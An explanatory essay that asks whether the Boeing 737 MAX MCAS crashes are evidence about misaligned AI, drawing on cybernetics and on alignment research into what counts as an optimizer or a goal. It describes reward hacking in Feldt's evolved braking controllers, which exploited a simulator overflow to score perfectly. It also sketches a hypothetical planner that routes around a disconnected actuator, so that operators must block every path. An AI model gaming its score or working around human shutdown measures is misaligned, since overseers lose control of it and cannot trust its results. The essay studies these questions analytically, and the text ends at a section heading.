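# Whether accidents in automated control systems are good evidence about misaligned AI

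## How control automation works, and how it failed on the Boeing 737 MAX

Control automation is hardware and software that reads sensors and moves a machine's controls by rules its designers fixed in advance. Airliners have crashed because such automation acted on false sensor data and applied a rule where it did not fit. Some writers cite these crashes as early cases of the danger posed by an AI that pursues the wrong goal, while others think the comparison mistakes a brittle rule for a goal.

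Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. They make a useful test case because investigators in several countries examined the software's part in them and published their findings, and because the flight data look, at first sight, much like a machine working against its crew.

### Sensors, rules and feedback

A furnace controlled by a thermostat has all the basic parts of a control system. The thermometer is the sensor. The control law is the rule that turns the sensor's readings into commands. Here, it switches the furnace on when the reading is a degree below the temperature set on the dial and off when it is a degree above. The furnace is the actuator, the part that acts on the world. Its heat raises the thermometer's reading until the control law switches the furnace off. This effect of the system's actions on its later readings is called feedback,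 and it lets a simple rule keep a house near 20 °C without predicting the weather.

Feedback also determines what a faulty sensor does. If the thermostat is set to 20 °C and the thermometer reads five degrees low, the furnace heats the house to 25 °C and the loop holds it there. If the thermometer sticks at 15 °C instead, the furnace never stops, because heating the house doesn't change the reading. In both cases the furnace and the rule are working as designed. Turning off the furnace at the wall will stop the heating, but opening a window won't.

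Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, worry about a different sort of machine. An optimizer is a system that selects, from many possible actions, those that score best on some objective, and tries others when the first are blocked. It is misaligned when its objective differs from what its makers or users want. Suppose an optimizer replaced the thermostat, with the objective of keeping the thermometer's reading at 20 °C. If someone turned the furnace off at the wall, a thermostat could do nothing more, because it can only signal the furnace, but the optimizer would turn on the oven or the electric heaters. If holding a lamp to the thermometer were easier than heating the house, it would do that instead, because its objective includes the reading but not the comfort of the people who live there.

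### What MCAS was for

The software involved in the 737 MAX crashes was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. The MAX is a version of the older 737 NG with larger engines, which Boeing mounted higher and farther forward. The new engines changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). The US National Transportation Safety Board reports in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* that Boeing's tests and analysis during preliminary design showed that the engines and their housings tended to push the nose up at high angles of attack and medium speeds.

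Near a stall (the point where the wing stops producing enough lift) and in hard turns, US rules require that the control column take at least a certain amount of force to pull. According to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, 2020), which certifies American aircraft, the column on the MAX would have felt lighter than the rules allow in some small areas of the flight envelope. Airline flights do not normally enter those areas, but the rules still apply there.

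Boeing responded with both aerodynamic changes and software. The software, MCAS, was added to an existing function that adjusts the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. An electric motor tilts the whole stabilizer, and the stabilizer's angle, called the trim, determines how hard the pilot has to push or pull to hold the nose where it is. Tilting the stabilizer nose-down while the pilot is pulling up makes the column feel heavier, as the rules required. Later in development Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, where the tail surfaces have less effect and the stabilizer has to move further to produce the same change in feel.

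Press reports, such as DW's *Crashed Lion Air plane not airworthy* (2018), often inaccurately called MCAS an anti-stall system. The MAX needed MCAS to meet the requirement on handling and column force. Boeing and the FAA tested the aircraft's basic stall behaviour with and without the function, and found that it complied with the rules both ways. The mistake is easy to understand, since MCAS worked near the stall, and the NTSB records that its low-speed extension was meant to improve the aircraft's stall behaviour and help pilots identify a stall more clearly. Still, the label has done some damage to the comparison with AI. Calling MCAS a system for preventing stalls, rather than a device that makes the column heavier, suggests that it had an outcome to secure, and makes it easy to conclude that it crashed the aircraft in pursuit of that outcome.

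### The original logic

As Boeing first delivered it, the control law worked in this order, going by the descriptions from the NTSB and the FAA:

1. MCAS could act only in manual flight, with the autopilot off, and only with the flaps fully up. (Flaps are the panels that extend from the wing for takeoff and landing.)
2. The aircraft carries two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the fuselage. The law used the reading from one of them.
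3. If that reading rose above a threshold, which varied with speed, the flight control computer tilted the stabilizer nose-down at 0.27 degrees per second. One command could move it by up to 2.5 degrees at low speed, and by less at high speed.
4. Once the reading fell below the threshold, the computer moved the stabilizer back to where it had been.
5. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement at any time with the electric trim switches on the control wheel. When they let go of the switch, the law reset. If the reading was still high five seconds later, the computer issued a further nose-down command, and it did so regardless of where the stabilizer already stood.

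A full low-speed command at that rate takes a little over nine seconds. The flight recorders show that the first movements lasted nine and ten seconds on the flights described below, so the control law was operating as designed.

The fifth step caused the most trouble. It has some sense to it if the reading is true: a pilot who has retrimmed but is still at a high angle of attack presumably still needs the heavier column. With a false reading that never drops, it turns the pilot's own correction into the trigger for the next command. Nose-up trim of any duration was enough to start the cycle again. (The redesigned law allows one command for each high-angle event.)

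Crews could disconnect the system with two switches on the centre stand, marked STAB TRIM CUTOUT. These cut the trim motor off from both the software and the pilots' own trim switches, so the pilots then had to trim by turning a wheel by hand.

### Three flights

The first of the three flights, a Lion Air service from Denpasar to Jakarta, ended safely. It was the aircraft's last flight before the accident. The aircraft's left angle-of-attack sensor, a replacement, read about 20° higher than the right one. The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019) reports that a repair shop in Miramar, Florida, had miscalibrated the replacement while refurbishing it.

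As the nose lifted for takeoff, the captain's stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of an approaching stall, went off and continued until landing. The captain's airspeed and altitude displays disagreed with the first officer's. After the crew retracted the flaps, the stabilizer moved nose-down for ten seconds, and the crew trimmed the nose back up. After this had happened several times, they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself, and the captain moved the trim cutout switches to CUTOUT. He later returned them to normal, but the problem came back almost at once, and he cut the trim out again. The crew worked through three checklists, including one for a runaway stabilizer, and trimmed with the hand wheel for the rest of the flight. After landing, the captain told an engineer about the airspeed and altitude disagreements and a warning light. The maintenance log had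 no record of the constant stick shaker or the runaway-stabilizer checklist.

The same aircraft took off from Jakarta the next morning, 29 October 2018, as Lion Air flight 610, with a different crew. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's accident investigator, gives an almost second-by-second history of the flight. The two sensors' readings already differed by about 21° on the runway. The stick shaker started as the nose wheel left the ground, and within seconds the first officer called out that the airspeeds disagreed. He asked the controller what altitude the radar showed. The captain asked for the emergency steps for unreliable airspeed.

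About two minutes into the flight the flaps were fully retracted, and MCAS drove the stabilizer nose-down for ten seconds, from 6.1 to 3.8 units on the trim scale. The aircraft lost about 600 feet. The captain trimmed nose-up and had the first officer extend the flaps again. MCAS works only with the flaps retracted, so it issued no commands for almost two minutes. KNKT's log does show some automatic nose-down trim in that time, one input of eight seconds and several of one or two. These presumably came from the older trim function, which works with the flaps extended and to which Boeing had added MCAS. Then the flaps were retracted again. The cockpit voice recording contains no discussion of this, and it seems unlikely that either pilot connected the flaps with the trouble, since a pilot who did would have had no reason to retract them.

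From that moment the recorder shows more than 20 automatic nose-down inputs in about six minutes. KNKT's log lists 21 MCAS commands while the captain was flying, each followed by nose-up trim from the crew. The captain cut most of the commands short after a few seconds and usually trimmed back for at least as long. This kept the trim roughly between 4.5 and 6.3 units, not far from where it had begun, but neither pilot used the cutout switches. Meanwhile, the first officer was reading aloud the checklist for unreliable airspeed, after at first being unable to find it, and air traffic control gave the flight seven heading changes in about five minutes.

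Then the captain asked the first officer to take over. The next command ran for eight seconds and took the trim from 5.4 units to 3.4. The first officer replied with one second of nose-up trim. After a shorter command and another of eight seconds, the trim was at 1.3 units and the first officer was pulling on the column with 82 pounds of force. He told the captain that the aircraft was flying down. Two more seconds of nose-up trim did not change the recorded trim. One more command took it to 0.3 units, and the pull on the column reached 93 pounds. Less than a minute after the captain had asked the first officer to take over, the aircraft was descending at more than 10,000 feet per minute. It crashed, killing all 189 people on board.

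In that last minute, the software followed the same control law as it had since the flaps came up. Its commands lasted longer because the pilots didn't interrupt them as early, and they added up because the pilots' corrections were shorter. This is the part of the log most likely to make the software look like an opponent.

The third flight was Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, from Addis Ababa to Nairobi on 10 March 2019. Four months earlier, the FAA had issued an emergency directive that described the symptoms of a false high reading and told crews to set the cutout switches and leave them set for the rest of the flight. Shortly after liftoff, the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5°, which was 59.2° above the right sensor's. The stick shaker started and the airspeed readings diverged, as they had in Jakarta.

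With the flaps up and the autopilot off, the automated system moved the stabilizer nose-down for nine seconds. The captain trimmed back part of the way. Five seconds after he released the trim switch, the system moved the stabilizer nose-down again. He fully countered the second movement, but the aircraft was still out of trim from the first. The crew discussed the cutout switches and then, judging from the flight data, used them.

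That stopped MCAS, but it left the stabilizer tilted nose-down and disabled the electric trim, which would have been the quickest way to correct it. The pilots had to keep pulling on the column to stay level, and their attempts to move the stabilizer with the hand wheel failed at the speed they had reached. About 32 seconds before impact, the recorder shows two brief electric nose-up inputs, so the trim motor had power again, presumably because someone had reconnected it to get the nose up. Five seconds after those inputs, MCAS issued another nose-down command, and the aircraft pitched into the ground, killing all 157 people on board.

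### What the investigators found

KNKT named nine contributing factors in the Lion Air crash, without ranking them by importance. It defines a contributing factor as an action, omission, event or condition without which the accident would have been less likely or less severe. *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy 2019) quotes three of them. One is that MCAS relied on a single sensor, which made it vulnerable to false input from that sensor. Another is that, because of gaps in the maintenance log, the mechanics in Jakarta and the accident crew lacked information they could have used. The third is that the crew did not effectively manage the combination of alerts, repeated MCAS commands and radio calls. KNKT attributed this to the difficulty of the situation and to weaknesses in flying and communication that had already appeared in the pilots' training.

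KNKT also concluded that the design's assumptions about crew response, coupled with the repeated commands, were wrong. Boeing had followed FAA guidance that pilots would respond to a change in flight conditions within three seconds, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*. The Lion Air pilots took longer. KNKT's log shows about eleven seconds between the start of the first nose-down movement and the first nose-up trim.

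The repair shop did not catch the sensor's miscalibration. KNKT verified that a test at installation would have revealed it, but could not establish that the mechanics had performed the test properly. The cockpit was also supposed to show a message when the two sensors disagreed, but according to the FAA, that message worked on the MAX as delivered only if the airline had chosen an optional angle-of-attack display.

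One of KNKT's investigators, Nurcahyo Utomo, told reporters that the nine factors "have to happen together", and that without any one of them there would have been no crash. KNKT's own definition is weaker and easier to defend, since it requires only that a factor made the accident more likely or worse. The flight from Denpasar shows that one change could be enough to prevent a crash. It had the same aircraft, bad sensor and software, but its crew switched off the electric trim and landed safely. There is no similar comparison to show whether a better maintenance log would also have prevented the crash.

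Investigators disagreed publicly about the Ethiopian crash. *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), by Ethiopia's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau (EAIB), attributes it to repeated nose-down inputs from MCAS that the pilots had not commanded, triggered by a false angle-of-attack reading, and to an "unrecoverable activation system". The Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives reproduces this statement of probable cause.

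Investigators largely agree on the software's role. The French investigation bureau, the BEA (2023), said it agreed with the Ethiopian analysis of MCAS's contribution, and the NTSB also accepts that false readings caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly until the aircraft hit the ground. The investigators disagree about three other things.

EAIB and the NTSB disagreed about what caused the false reading. EAIB attributed it to an electrical fault in the aircraft. The NTSB found that the sensor's vane had broken off after hitting something, most likely a bird, and complained that EAIB had received the evidence for this and left it out. They also disagreed about what pilots knew about MCAS. EAIB found that flight crews lacked documentation on it. The NTSB called that finding misleading, because Boeing had sent the information to every 737 MAX operator four months before the crash.

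The third is the crew's performance, which both foreign agencies had asked EAIB to analyse more thoroughly. The BEA, as quoted by Flightradar24, held that the crew's inadequate actions and poor coordination contributed to the chain of events, especially in the first phase of the flight, before MCAS activated. The final report left out the American comments, so the NTSB took the unusual step of publishing them itself (NTSB, 2022). It published a second set in January 2023, saying that EAIB had made substantive changes after the NTSB's review.

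None of the agencies was neutral. The NTSB represents the country that built the aircraft, and EAIB the country whose airline flew it. The NTSB cites specific evidence about the physical cause, which is a reason to favor its account. But who is right about the bird hardly matters for the comparison with AI, because a repair shop's error, a bird and a wiring fault all count as sensor faults, meaning false readings whose cause is independent of the system's goal. No investigator suggested that MCAS helped produce the reading that triggered it.

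### Four separate strands

People who cite the crashes tend to treat one cause as the only one, so it helps to consider each cause separately.

The failure began with a false sensor reading that the aircraft's own checks were poorly suited to catch. According to the FAA, the unit that passes sensor data to the flight control computers checks for electrical failures such as an open or short circuit. A sensor that is miscalibrated, or has a bent or broken vane, can still have a working circuit, so the unit passes on its wrong reading marked "valid". The readings from the two sensors differed by 20° on one aircraft and 59° on the other, so comparing them could have revealed the error. The redesigned software makes this comparison, which the original control law did not.

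MCAS also failed because it followed a fixed rule. Half a minute after the first MCAS command on flight 610, an automatic voice in the cockpit was warning of low airspeed while the two airspeed displays read 306 and 318 knots. A pilot with time to think would see that these could not all be right. The control law did not check for such conflicts. It consisted of a threshold and a few conditions, and it used airspeed only to set the size of the response. This is brittleness, the failure of a fixed rule on inputs it was not built for. The code executed as written, so this was not a software malfunction. The FAA later approved a redesigned MCAS that keeps the original activation thresholds for normal conditions, which suggests that it considered the rule sound when the sensor reading is correct.

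The repeated command is a distinct fault, and probably the one that made the malfunction catastrophic rather than a nuisance. All three crews got through the first nose-down movement. But each command moved the stabilizer by a further increment, regardless of its current position, and after enough of them the pilots could no longer hold the nose up with the column alone. The repetition also makes MCAS look persistent in the flight data. But extending the flaps stopped its commands on flight 610, and the cutout switches stopped them on flight 302. MCAS had no other means of pushing the nose down, and its commands resumed only when the crew reversed those actions.

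The last part of the failure was what people expected of pilots. Boeing had classed an erroneous MCAS activation as a moderate hazard because it expected pilots to recognize the movement quickly and respond correctly. After the first crash, the FAA concluded, partly from the Denpasar flight, that an average crew with no prior warning could handle the problem using existing procedures. A year later, the NTSB reviewed all three flights and found that the crews had responded in three different ways, none of which matched what Boeing had assumed. Even the Denpasar crew, who landed the plane, went through several rounds of nose-down trim before using the cutout switches, and then switched the system back on.

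## Telling a brittle rule from the pursuit of a goal

On Lion Air flight 610, MCAS trimmed the nose down more than twenty times, and the captain kept trimming it back up. This could be described as a rule that kept firing or as a machine pursuing the goal of getting the nose down. If it was only a rule, the crash is at best indirect evidence about misaligned optimizers. People were arguing over the same choice of description well before airliners carried software.

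### Wiener and Samuel

The mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In his 1960 *Science* article, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, he argued against the popular belief that only what people have put into a machine can come out of it.

Wiener's evidence came from checkers. A simple game-playing program gives fixed weights to features of the board, such as pieces lost and room to move, and plays the move with the highest total. A learning program also periodically reviews past games and recalculates which weights best fit the wins. He reported that after 10 to 20 hours of this, such programs could clearly outplay their programmers, who had supplied the features but had not set the weights or foreseen the play that resulted.

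Wiener thought this became dangerous when the machine was also fast and its instructions were slightly off. A bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped six months earlier. A machine trained on war games could win on points while losing the country. The factory owner can switch off the machinery at any time, but he doesn't find out soon enough that he needs to. Wiener compared this to ataxia, in which a patient's muscles work but he cannot stand up because he cannot feel where his limbs are. He concluded that if we can't interfere with a machine once it is running, we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* quotes a 1949 draft for the *New York Times* in which he had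 already written that machines will do what we ask, which may not be what we ought to have asked.

Arthur Samuel, who had written IBM's checkers program, answered Wiener in *Science* four months later. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces the core of his reply. Samuel wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that apart from the odd malfunction "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own or "subsidiary intentions" derived from them by rules the programmer also specified. Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, still deplored Wiener's "later obsession with the dangers of automation", though he praised an earlier, more hopeful paper of Wiener's as level-headed.

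Wiener and Samuel differed more in tone than in substance. Wiener's bottle factory has no will, and every surplus bottle follows from the owner's instruction, so Samuel could have accepted the whole story. Samuel's phrase about subsidiary intentions describes how the trouble starts, when the machine derives an intermediate step from someone's instruction and nobody examines that step. Samuel denied that a purpose could originate in the machine, but Wiener's warning requires only that the purpose someone stated differ from the one they had in mind.

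Samuel's slogan fits some machines better than others, though. It implies that someone wrote down whatever the machine does, which was not quite true even of his own checkers program, since it adjusted its own weights. The slogan does fit MCAS, because Boeing's engineers wrote every condition in the control law, and the commands on flight 610 followed from those conditions and a faulty sensor reading.

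### Literal-minded in two senses

Wiener also compared automation to the magic in folk tales, which he called literal-minded. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes on a talisman for £200. An official from the factory where his son works soon tells him that the machinery has killed his son and that the company is sending £200 as consolation.

David Woods and Erik Hollnagel, who study how people work with automated systems, use "literal-minded" in a different sense in *Joint Cognitive Systems* (2006). They call an automaton literal-minded because it can't tell whether its model of the world matches the world it is in. Sidney Dekker and Woods make this the theme of *Wrong, Strong, and Silent* (2024) and apply it to the two 737 MAX crashes. They describe the risk that a system takes actions that would be right in the world it models while it operates in a different one.

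The talisman had no false information, and it delivered exactly £200 by a route the father would have ruled out had he thought of it. MCAS hardly had a model of its surroundings. It relied mostly on one number from one vane, and that number was false. A single nose-down command would have been reasonable if the reading had been true. An optimizer can go wrong in either way, because it has both an objective and a model of its surroundings. A fixed rule can have bad inputs or be badly written, as Boeing's was in allowing the command to repeat, but it contains no objective that could be the wrong one. Someone who says that literal-minded machines crashed two airliners, and that Wiener's warning has therefore come true, is using "literal-minded" in two different senses.

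### Proposed tests for a goal

The philosopher Daniel Dennett offered the most permissive test of whether a machine contains an objective. *The Intentional Stance* (1987) describes three ways to predict what a thing will do. One can apply the laws of physics (the physical stance), assume that the thing will work as its maker built it to work (the design stance), or treat it as a rational agent (the intentional stance). Taking the intentional stance means working out what the thing ought to believe and want given its situation, then predicting that it will do whatever serves those wants. For Dennett, anything whose behaviour this method predicts reliably and in detail really does have beliefs and desires.

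Dennett saw that explaining behavior by goals could become trivial. One can treat a lectern as an agent that wants to stay where it is, and the prediction never fails. He excluded the lectern because treating it as an agent gives us no predictions that we couldn't make already. But by that test, whether a system counts as having a goal depends on what the observer already knows. "It wants the nose down" would have helped a pilot who had never heard of MCAS predict what the plane would do. An engineer who had the control law could predict better without mentioning wants, and could also say what would make the nose-down commands stop.

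In *The ground of optimization*, Alex Flint leaves out beliefs and desires and looks at where a whole physical system ends up. An optimizing system, in his definition, tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a much larger set, the basin of attraction, and keeps doing so when something disturbs it on the way. His first example is a short program that finds the square root of two. It starts with a guess, x = 1, and repeatedly nudges x in the direction that lowers (x² − 2)². If someone overwrites x with 1.8 halfway through, the program still arrives at 1.41421. Most software would give a wrong answer or crash after such treatment. (Flint describes the basin as including every number the computer can store, which is too generous. From a negative guess this program heads for minus the square root of two, and from 100 it overshoots further at each step.)

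Flint treats optimization as a matter of degree. A ball in a valley is an optimizing system because it rolls to the bottom from wherever it starts, but a barrier on the slope will stop it. Adding a capable robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom makes the system more robust, because the robot can lift the ball over the barrier. Flint also asks how easily a small change would give the system a different target. Altering a few of the robot's memory registers could make it take the ball somewhere else, while no comparably small change would redirect a ball rolling under gravity.

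The obvious objection is that a ball in a valley seems a poor candidate for an optimizer. Counting the disturbances a system withstands is also difficult, because the result depends heavily on which disturbances one tries. A boulder will hold its position through storms that would drive off a person ordered to stand there, but it would be odd to conclude that the boulder is the better optimizer.

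Daniel Filan, an alignment researcher, argues against a related idea, that an optimizer is anything that makes an outcome much more likely than it would otherwise be. In *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, he points out that a bottle cap makes water far more likely to stay in a bottle, but is just a rigid object that some optimizer designed for that purpose. His other example is his own liver. He would be dead and earning nothing if it worked very differently, so his bank balance depends on it, but nobody would say that a liver optimizes bank balances. In a later review of the essay, Filan wrote that the view behind it is that agency is a mechanical fact about how a system works inside.

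Flint's definition excludes the bottle cap, since a cap that someone knocks off doesn't go back on. But it includes the ball, which Filan's excludes because a ball has no inner workings to speak of. Filan's approach requires looking inside the system, which is easy with MCAS because its logic fits on a page. It is harder with a large neural network, where researchers would first have to agree on what a search for good actions looks like among billions of numbers. *Defining optimization* treats this as a separate problem, since a definition may settle what an optimizer is without giving a workable method for checking a particular machine.

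*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar, Farquhar and colleagues, 2022) identifies agents by cause and effect rather than by what is inside them. Agents, roughly, are systems that would behave differently if their actions affected the world in a different way. A rock that happens to block a pipe doesn't qualify, because it wouldn't have been larger if the pipe had been wider. The formal version uses a causal graph with a node for each variable and a second node for the mechanism that sets it. For a decision, that mechanism is the policy, the rule linking observations to actions. The test is to change the mechanism that connects the action to its outcome and see whether the policy changes in response.

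Suppose, for example, that an installer wires a heat pump backwards, so that "on" cools the room. An ordinary thermostat reads 18 °C, switches the pump on, reads 17 °C, and leaves it on. It fails the test because it follows the same rule whichever way the pump is wired. A person living there would pass, because they would switch the pump off after an hour or so.

The test's answer depends, awkwardly, on how much of a machine's history one includes. If pumps had always cooled when "on", thermostat makers would have reversed the rule, so a thermostat and its maker, taken together, do adapt. The same is true of MCAS. After the crashes, Boeing rewrote the control law so that, according to the FAA, it stops moving the stabilizer while the pilots still have enough elevator movement to control the aircraft's pitch. The FAA's review took more than 22 months. Engineers and regulators did that adapting,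 not the computer on flight 610.

MacDermott, Fox, Belardinelli and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned the question from yes-or-no into a quantity. Their measure is close in spirit to Dennett's stance. Pick a candidate goal and suppose that the system favours actions that serve it, choosing each with a probability that rises with the action's expected payoff. A free parameter sets how strongly the payoff counts, and one uses the value that predicts best. The score is the average of

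log₂ (predicted probability of the action actually taken) − log₂ (1/n),

where n is the number of available actions. The second term is what blind guessing would achieve. If the goal tells us nothing, the score is 0. If it gives the actual choice between two actions a probability of three quarters each time, the score is about 0.58 bits, and if it predicts that choice perfectly, the score is 1 bit, the most that two actions allow. With 1,024 possible actions, the ceiling is 10 bits.

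This matches the intuition that a goal explains more about a chess player than about a light switch. But a thermostat with two settings can get the highest score possible for it, 1 bit, for the goal of keeping the room near 20 °C. The score also depends on which goal and situations one chooses. If following its own rule counts as a goal, every deterministic machine gets a perfect score.

### Four machines

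A model predictive controller, a type many engineers already use, falls between a thermostat and a planning agent. It contains a model of the system it controls and a cost function, which is a formula for how bad an outcome is. At each step it predicts the results of many possible sequences of commands and uses the formula to give each sequence a total score. It carries out the first command of the sequence with the lowest score, then takes new readings and starts again.

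Suppose a room is at 18 °C and its controller has a target of 20 °C. Each step of heating raises the temperature by 1 °C, and each step without heating lets it fall by 0.5 °C. The penalty is the squared distance from 20 °C after each step, plus 0.5 for every step of heating. Over two steps, heating twice gives 19 °C and then 20 °C, for a penalty of 1 + 0 + 1 = 2. Heating once and then stopping gives 3.75, waiting one step before heating gives 9, and doing nothing gives 15.25, so the controller turns the heat on. Now suppose the heat pump is wired backwards, so that it cools the room by 1 °C per step, and the controller's model includes that fact. Running the pump for both steps would bring the room to 16 °C, for a penalty of 26. Doing nothing is now the best option, so the controller leaves the pump off.

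This machine does literally minimize something, but it searches only among the commands its designers listed, so it will never evaluate an option such as plugging in a toaster. If nothing updates its model after the wiring mistake, it will keep cooling the room, just as the thermostat did.

| | Does a goal predict it better than its mechanism does? | What does it recover from? | Would it adapt if its actions had other effects? | Most it could score for goal-directedness |
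|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | Cold weather, an open window | No | 1 bit per decision |
| MCAS, original law | No | Very little | No | 1 bit, counting only "trim down" and "don't" |
| Model predictive controller | Sometimes; the cost function can be the shorter description | Disturbances that its model covers | Yes, if something updates the model | 4 bits with 16 possible commands |
| Planning agent | Usually | Many kinds of blocked route | Yes | Rises with the number of plans open to it |

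MCAS is worse than a thermostat at returning to a target after a disturbance. A thermostat brings a heated house back to 20 °C after someone opens and shuts a window. If MCAS's target was a fully nose-down stabilizer, the captain of flight 610 kept the stabilizer from reaching that position for minutes with ordinary thumb pressure on a switch.

The tests give consistent results for the thermostat's failure to adapt and for the planning agent, but less clear results for systems in between. A model predictive controller counts as an optimizer, and if its model includes a second actuator, it can even switch to another way of reaching its target. Fearing it would still be odd, because an optimizer is more worrying the wider the range of actions it can search and the more accurately it models the world beyond its assigned job.

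### A false reading, then a disconnected motor

Imagine two controllers, each meant to keep an aircraft's angle of attack below 14°. The true angle is a harmless 5°, but the sensor reads 25°. The first controller is a rule that runs the stabilizer motor nose-down if the reading is above 14°. The second is a planner that estimates how far each available action would reduce the angle and takes the most effective one. It estimates 6° for the stabilizer, 4° for the elevator, 2° for reducing thrust (which lowers the nose on most airliners with engines under the wings), and 0° for waiting.

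Both controllers now run the stabilizer nose-down, and both endanger the aircraft for the same reason. Their recordings are identical, so nobody could tell from this stage which controller was which.

Then the crew disconnects the stabilizer motor. The rule keeps signaling the dead motor, and the nose stays where the pilots put it. The planner may do the same at first. But it predicted that the nose would fall 6° and measures no change, so it lowers its estimate of the stabilizer's effect to zero, and the elevator becomes its best option. If the pilots hold the elevator still, it reduces thrust. To stop the planner, the pilots have to find and block every route, including ones they haven't thought of.

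The planner's next action depends on whether its objective refers to the true angle or to the first sensor's reading. If the objective is to keep the true angle below 14°, checking the second sensor should be enough to make the planner stop pushing, since it can work out that the angle is already 5°. If the objective refers to the reading, the second sensor makes no difference, and the planner will keep pushing until the reading falls. A rule has neither objective, and a designer would have to add a line comparing the sensors.

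However, disconnecting one motor gives only weak evidence of whether a system is following a rule or planning. A rule with a fallback, such as "if the stabilizer does not respond, use the elevator", would look like a planner until someone blocked the elevator too, and a planner that could control only the stabilizer would look like a rule. The only way to tell them apart is to block several routes to the goal, leave open some that the designer didn't list, and see whether the system finds them. The cutout switches on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 therefore settle less than one might hope. MCAS could control only the stabilizer, so even a planner in its place would have been unable to act while the motor was disconnected.

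### Two failures to stop an aircraft

On 14 September 1993, Lufthansa flight 2904, an Airbus A320, landed at Warsaw in heavy rain. The crew expected a crosswind and wind shear, so they came in fast and with the right wing low. The right main wheels touched down about nine seconds before the left ones.

The aircraft's software used sensors to determine whether the plane had landed, because spoilers (panels that destroy the wing's lift) and reverse thrust can be disastrous in the air. The spoilers would come up only if both main landing gear legs carried enough weight or the wheels were turning at 72 knots or more. Reverse thrust required enough weight on both legs. The left wheels were still in the air and the others were sliding on a film of water, so neither condition was met. By the time the left wheels came down, the aircraft was past the middle of the runway. It ran off the end and hit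 an embankment, and two people died. The Polish investigators mainly blamed the crew's decisions about the wind, but they also listed the design features that limited the use of the brakes.

Five years later Robert Feldt, a software researcher, published experiments on another way of stopping aircraft, an arresting system, in which a hook on the aircraft catches a cable and a controller sets the cable's braking force. Feldt wanted many different programs for the same job, hoping they wouldn't all fail together, and he generated them by simulated evolution. A computer produced candidate programs at random, tested each in a flight simulator, kept the high scorers, varied them and repeated the process. Programs lost points for putting too much force on the aircraft, the cable or the pilot.

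*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune, Misevic and colleagues, 2020), a collection of such stories, retells what happened. Evolution soon produced controllers with almost perfect scores, even for heavy bombers, which was suspicious because the problem was supposed to be hard. The controllers were braking with enormous force, which could have torn the aircraft apart on a real runway. But the number was too large for the simulator to store, so it rolled over to zero, and the scoring program recorded a perfectly gentle stop.

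Warsaw and Feldt's simulator make a better comparison than the usual one between a crashed airliner and an imaginary superintelligence, because their tasks are nearly the same. At Warsaw, the sensors correctly detected that the wheels were turning too slowly and the left leg was unloaded, but the designers' rule for recognizing a landing didn't cover this one. The aircraft had no score that late braking improved. In Feldt's simulator, the search arrived at a bad result because that result scored well. This is reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without doing what the measure was meant to track.

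The two would also respond differently to a repair. If Airbus lowers the weight needed to register a landing, the software will register more landings and won't develop a new way to delay the brakes. But if Feldt fixes the overflow and runs the evolution again, the search will exploit any other bug it finds that raises the score.

The optimizer in Feldt's experiment, though, was the evolutionary search. Each finished controller was a fixed program that turned measurements into brake commands, and it was no more trying to raise its score than the Airbus software was. In Filan's terms the controllers were bottle caps, made by an optimizer without being optimizers themselves. Someone who investigated only a crash caused by one of them would find a rule issuing an absurd command, and might well class it with the Warsaw accident. To see the difference, they would have to know how the rule was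 produced. This is a reason both not to read goals into accident records and not to dismiss every failure of a fixed program as mere brittleness.

### The claim that MCAS was aligned

In 2026 a contributor to LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers write, argued that MCAS was an aligned system that made a mistake. Other writers usually compare it to a misaligned AI because it resisted correction. The argument uses a common definition by the researcher Paul Christiano, under which an AI is aligned if it is trying to do what its operator wants. MCAS lowered the nose when its data showed the nose too high, as its designers intended, but the data were false. The contributor concludes that an aligned system has already killed 346 people, and that solving alignment won't be enough to make AI safe.

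The author responds to several objections. One is that MCAS isn't AI. The author replies that Boeing could have implemented it with a neural network, and that the claim was about aligned systems anyway. Another is that MCAS together with its sensors plainly did not do what anyone wanted, so the aircraft as a whole was misaligned. The author accepts this, but says that MCAS itself was still aligned, and that a well-meaning AI could be part of a bad system in the same way. A third objection is that the designers would have wanted MCAS to ignore a broken sensor if anyone had asked them. The author replies that this confuses trying to do what people want with succeeding.

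Readers questioned this definition of alignment. One pointed out that if MCAS is aligned, then so are cars and nearly every other machine that can hurt someone. Others distinguished between doing what the designers programmed and doing what they wanted, or suggested splitting alignment into having the right objective and pursuing it competently in unfamiliar conditions.

The comparison with the car seems decisive to me as an objection, if not to the author's conclusion then to the example.

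A machine without an objective can't have the wrong one, so calling it aligned tells us nothing. The argument depends on the word "trying", and MCAS fails the tests that would give that word meaning. Replacing MCAS with a neural network wouldn't fix this. A network that reproduced the same control law would follow the same rule, and one that had learned something else in training would raise the separate problem of goal misgeneralization. The conclusion holds without the MCAS example, since a doctor who wants her patient to recover can still prescribe the wrong drug because a laboratory mixed up the samples. But the doctor has an aim that her mistake frustrated. MCAS had no aim, so it is better described as neither aligned nor misaligned.

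### Which goal did MCAS have?

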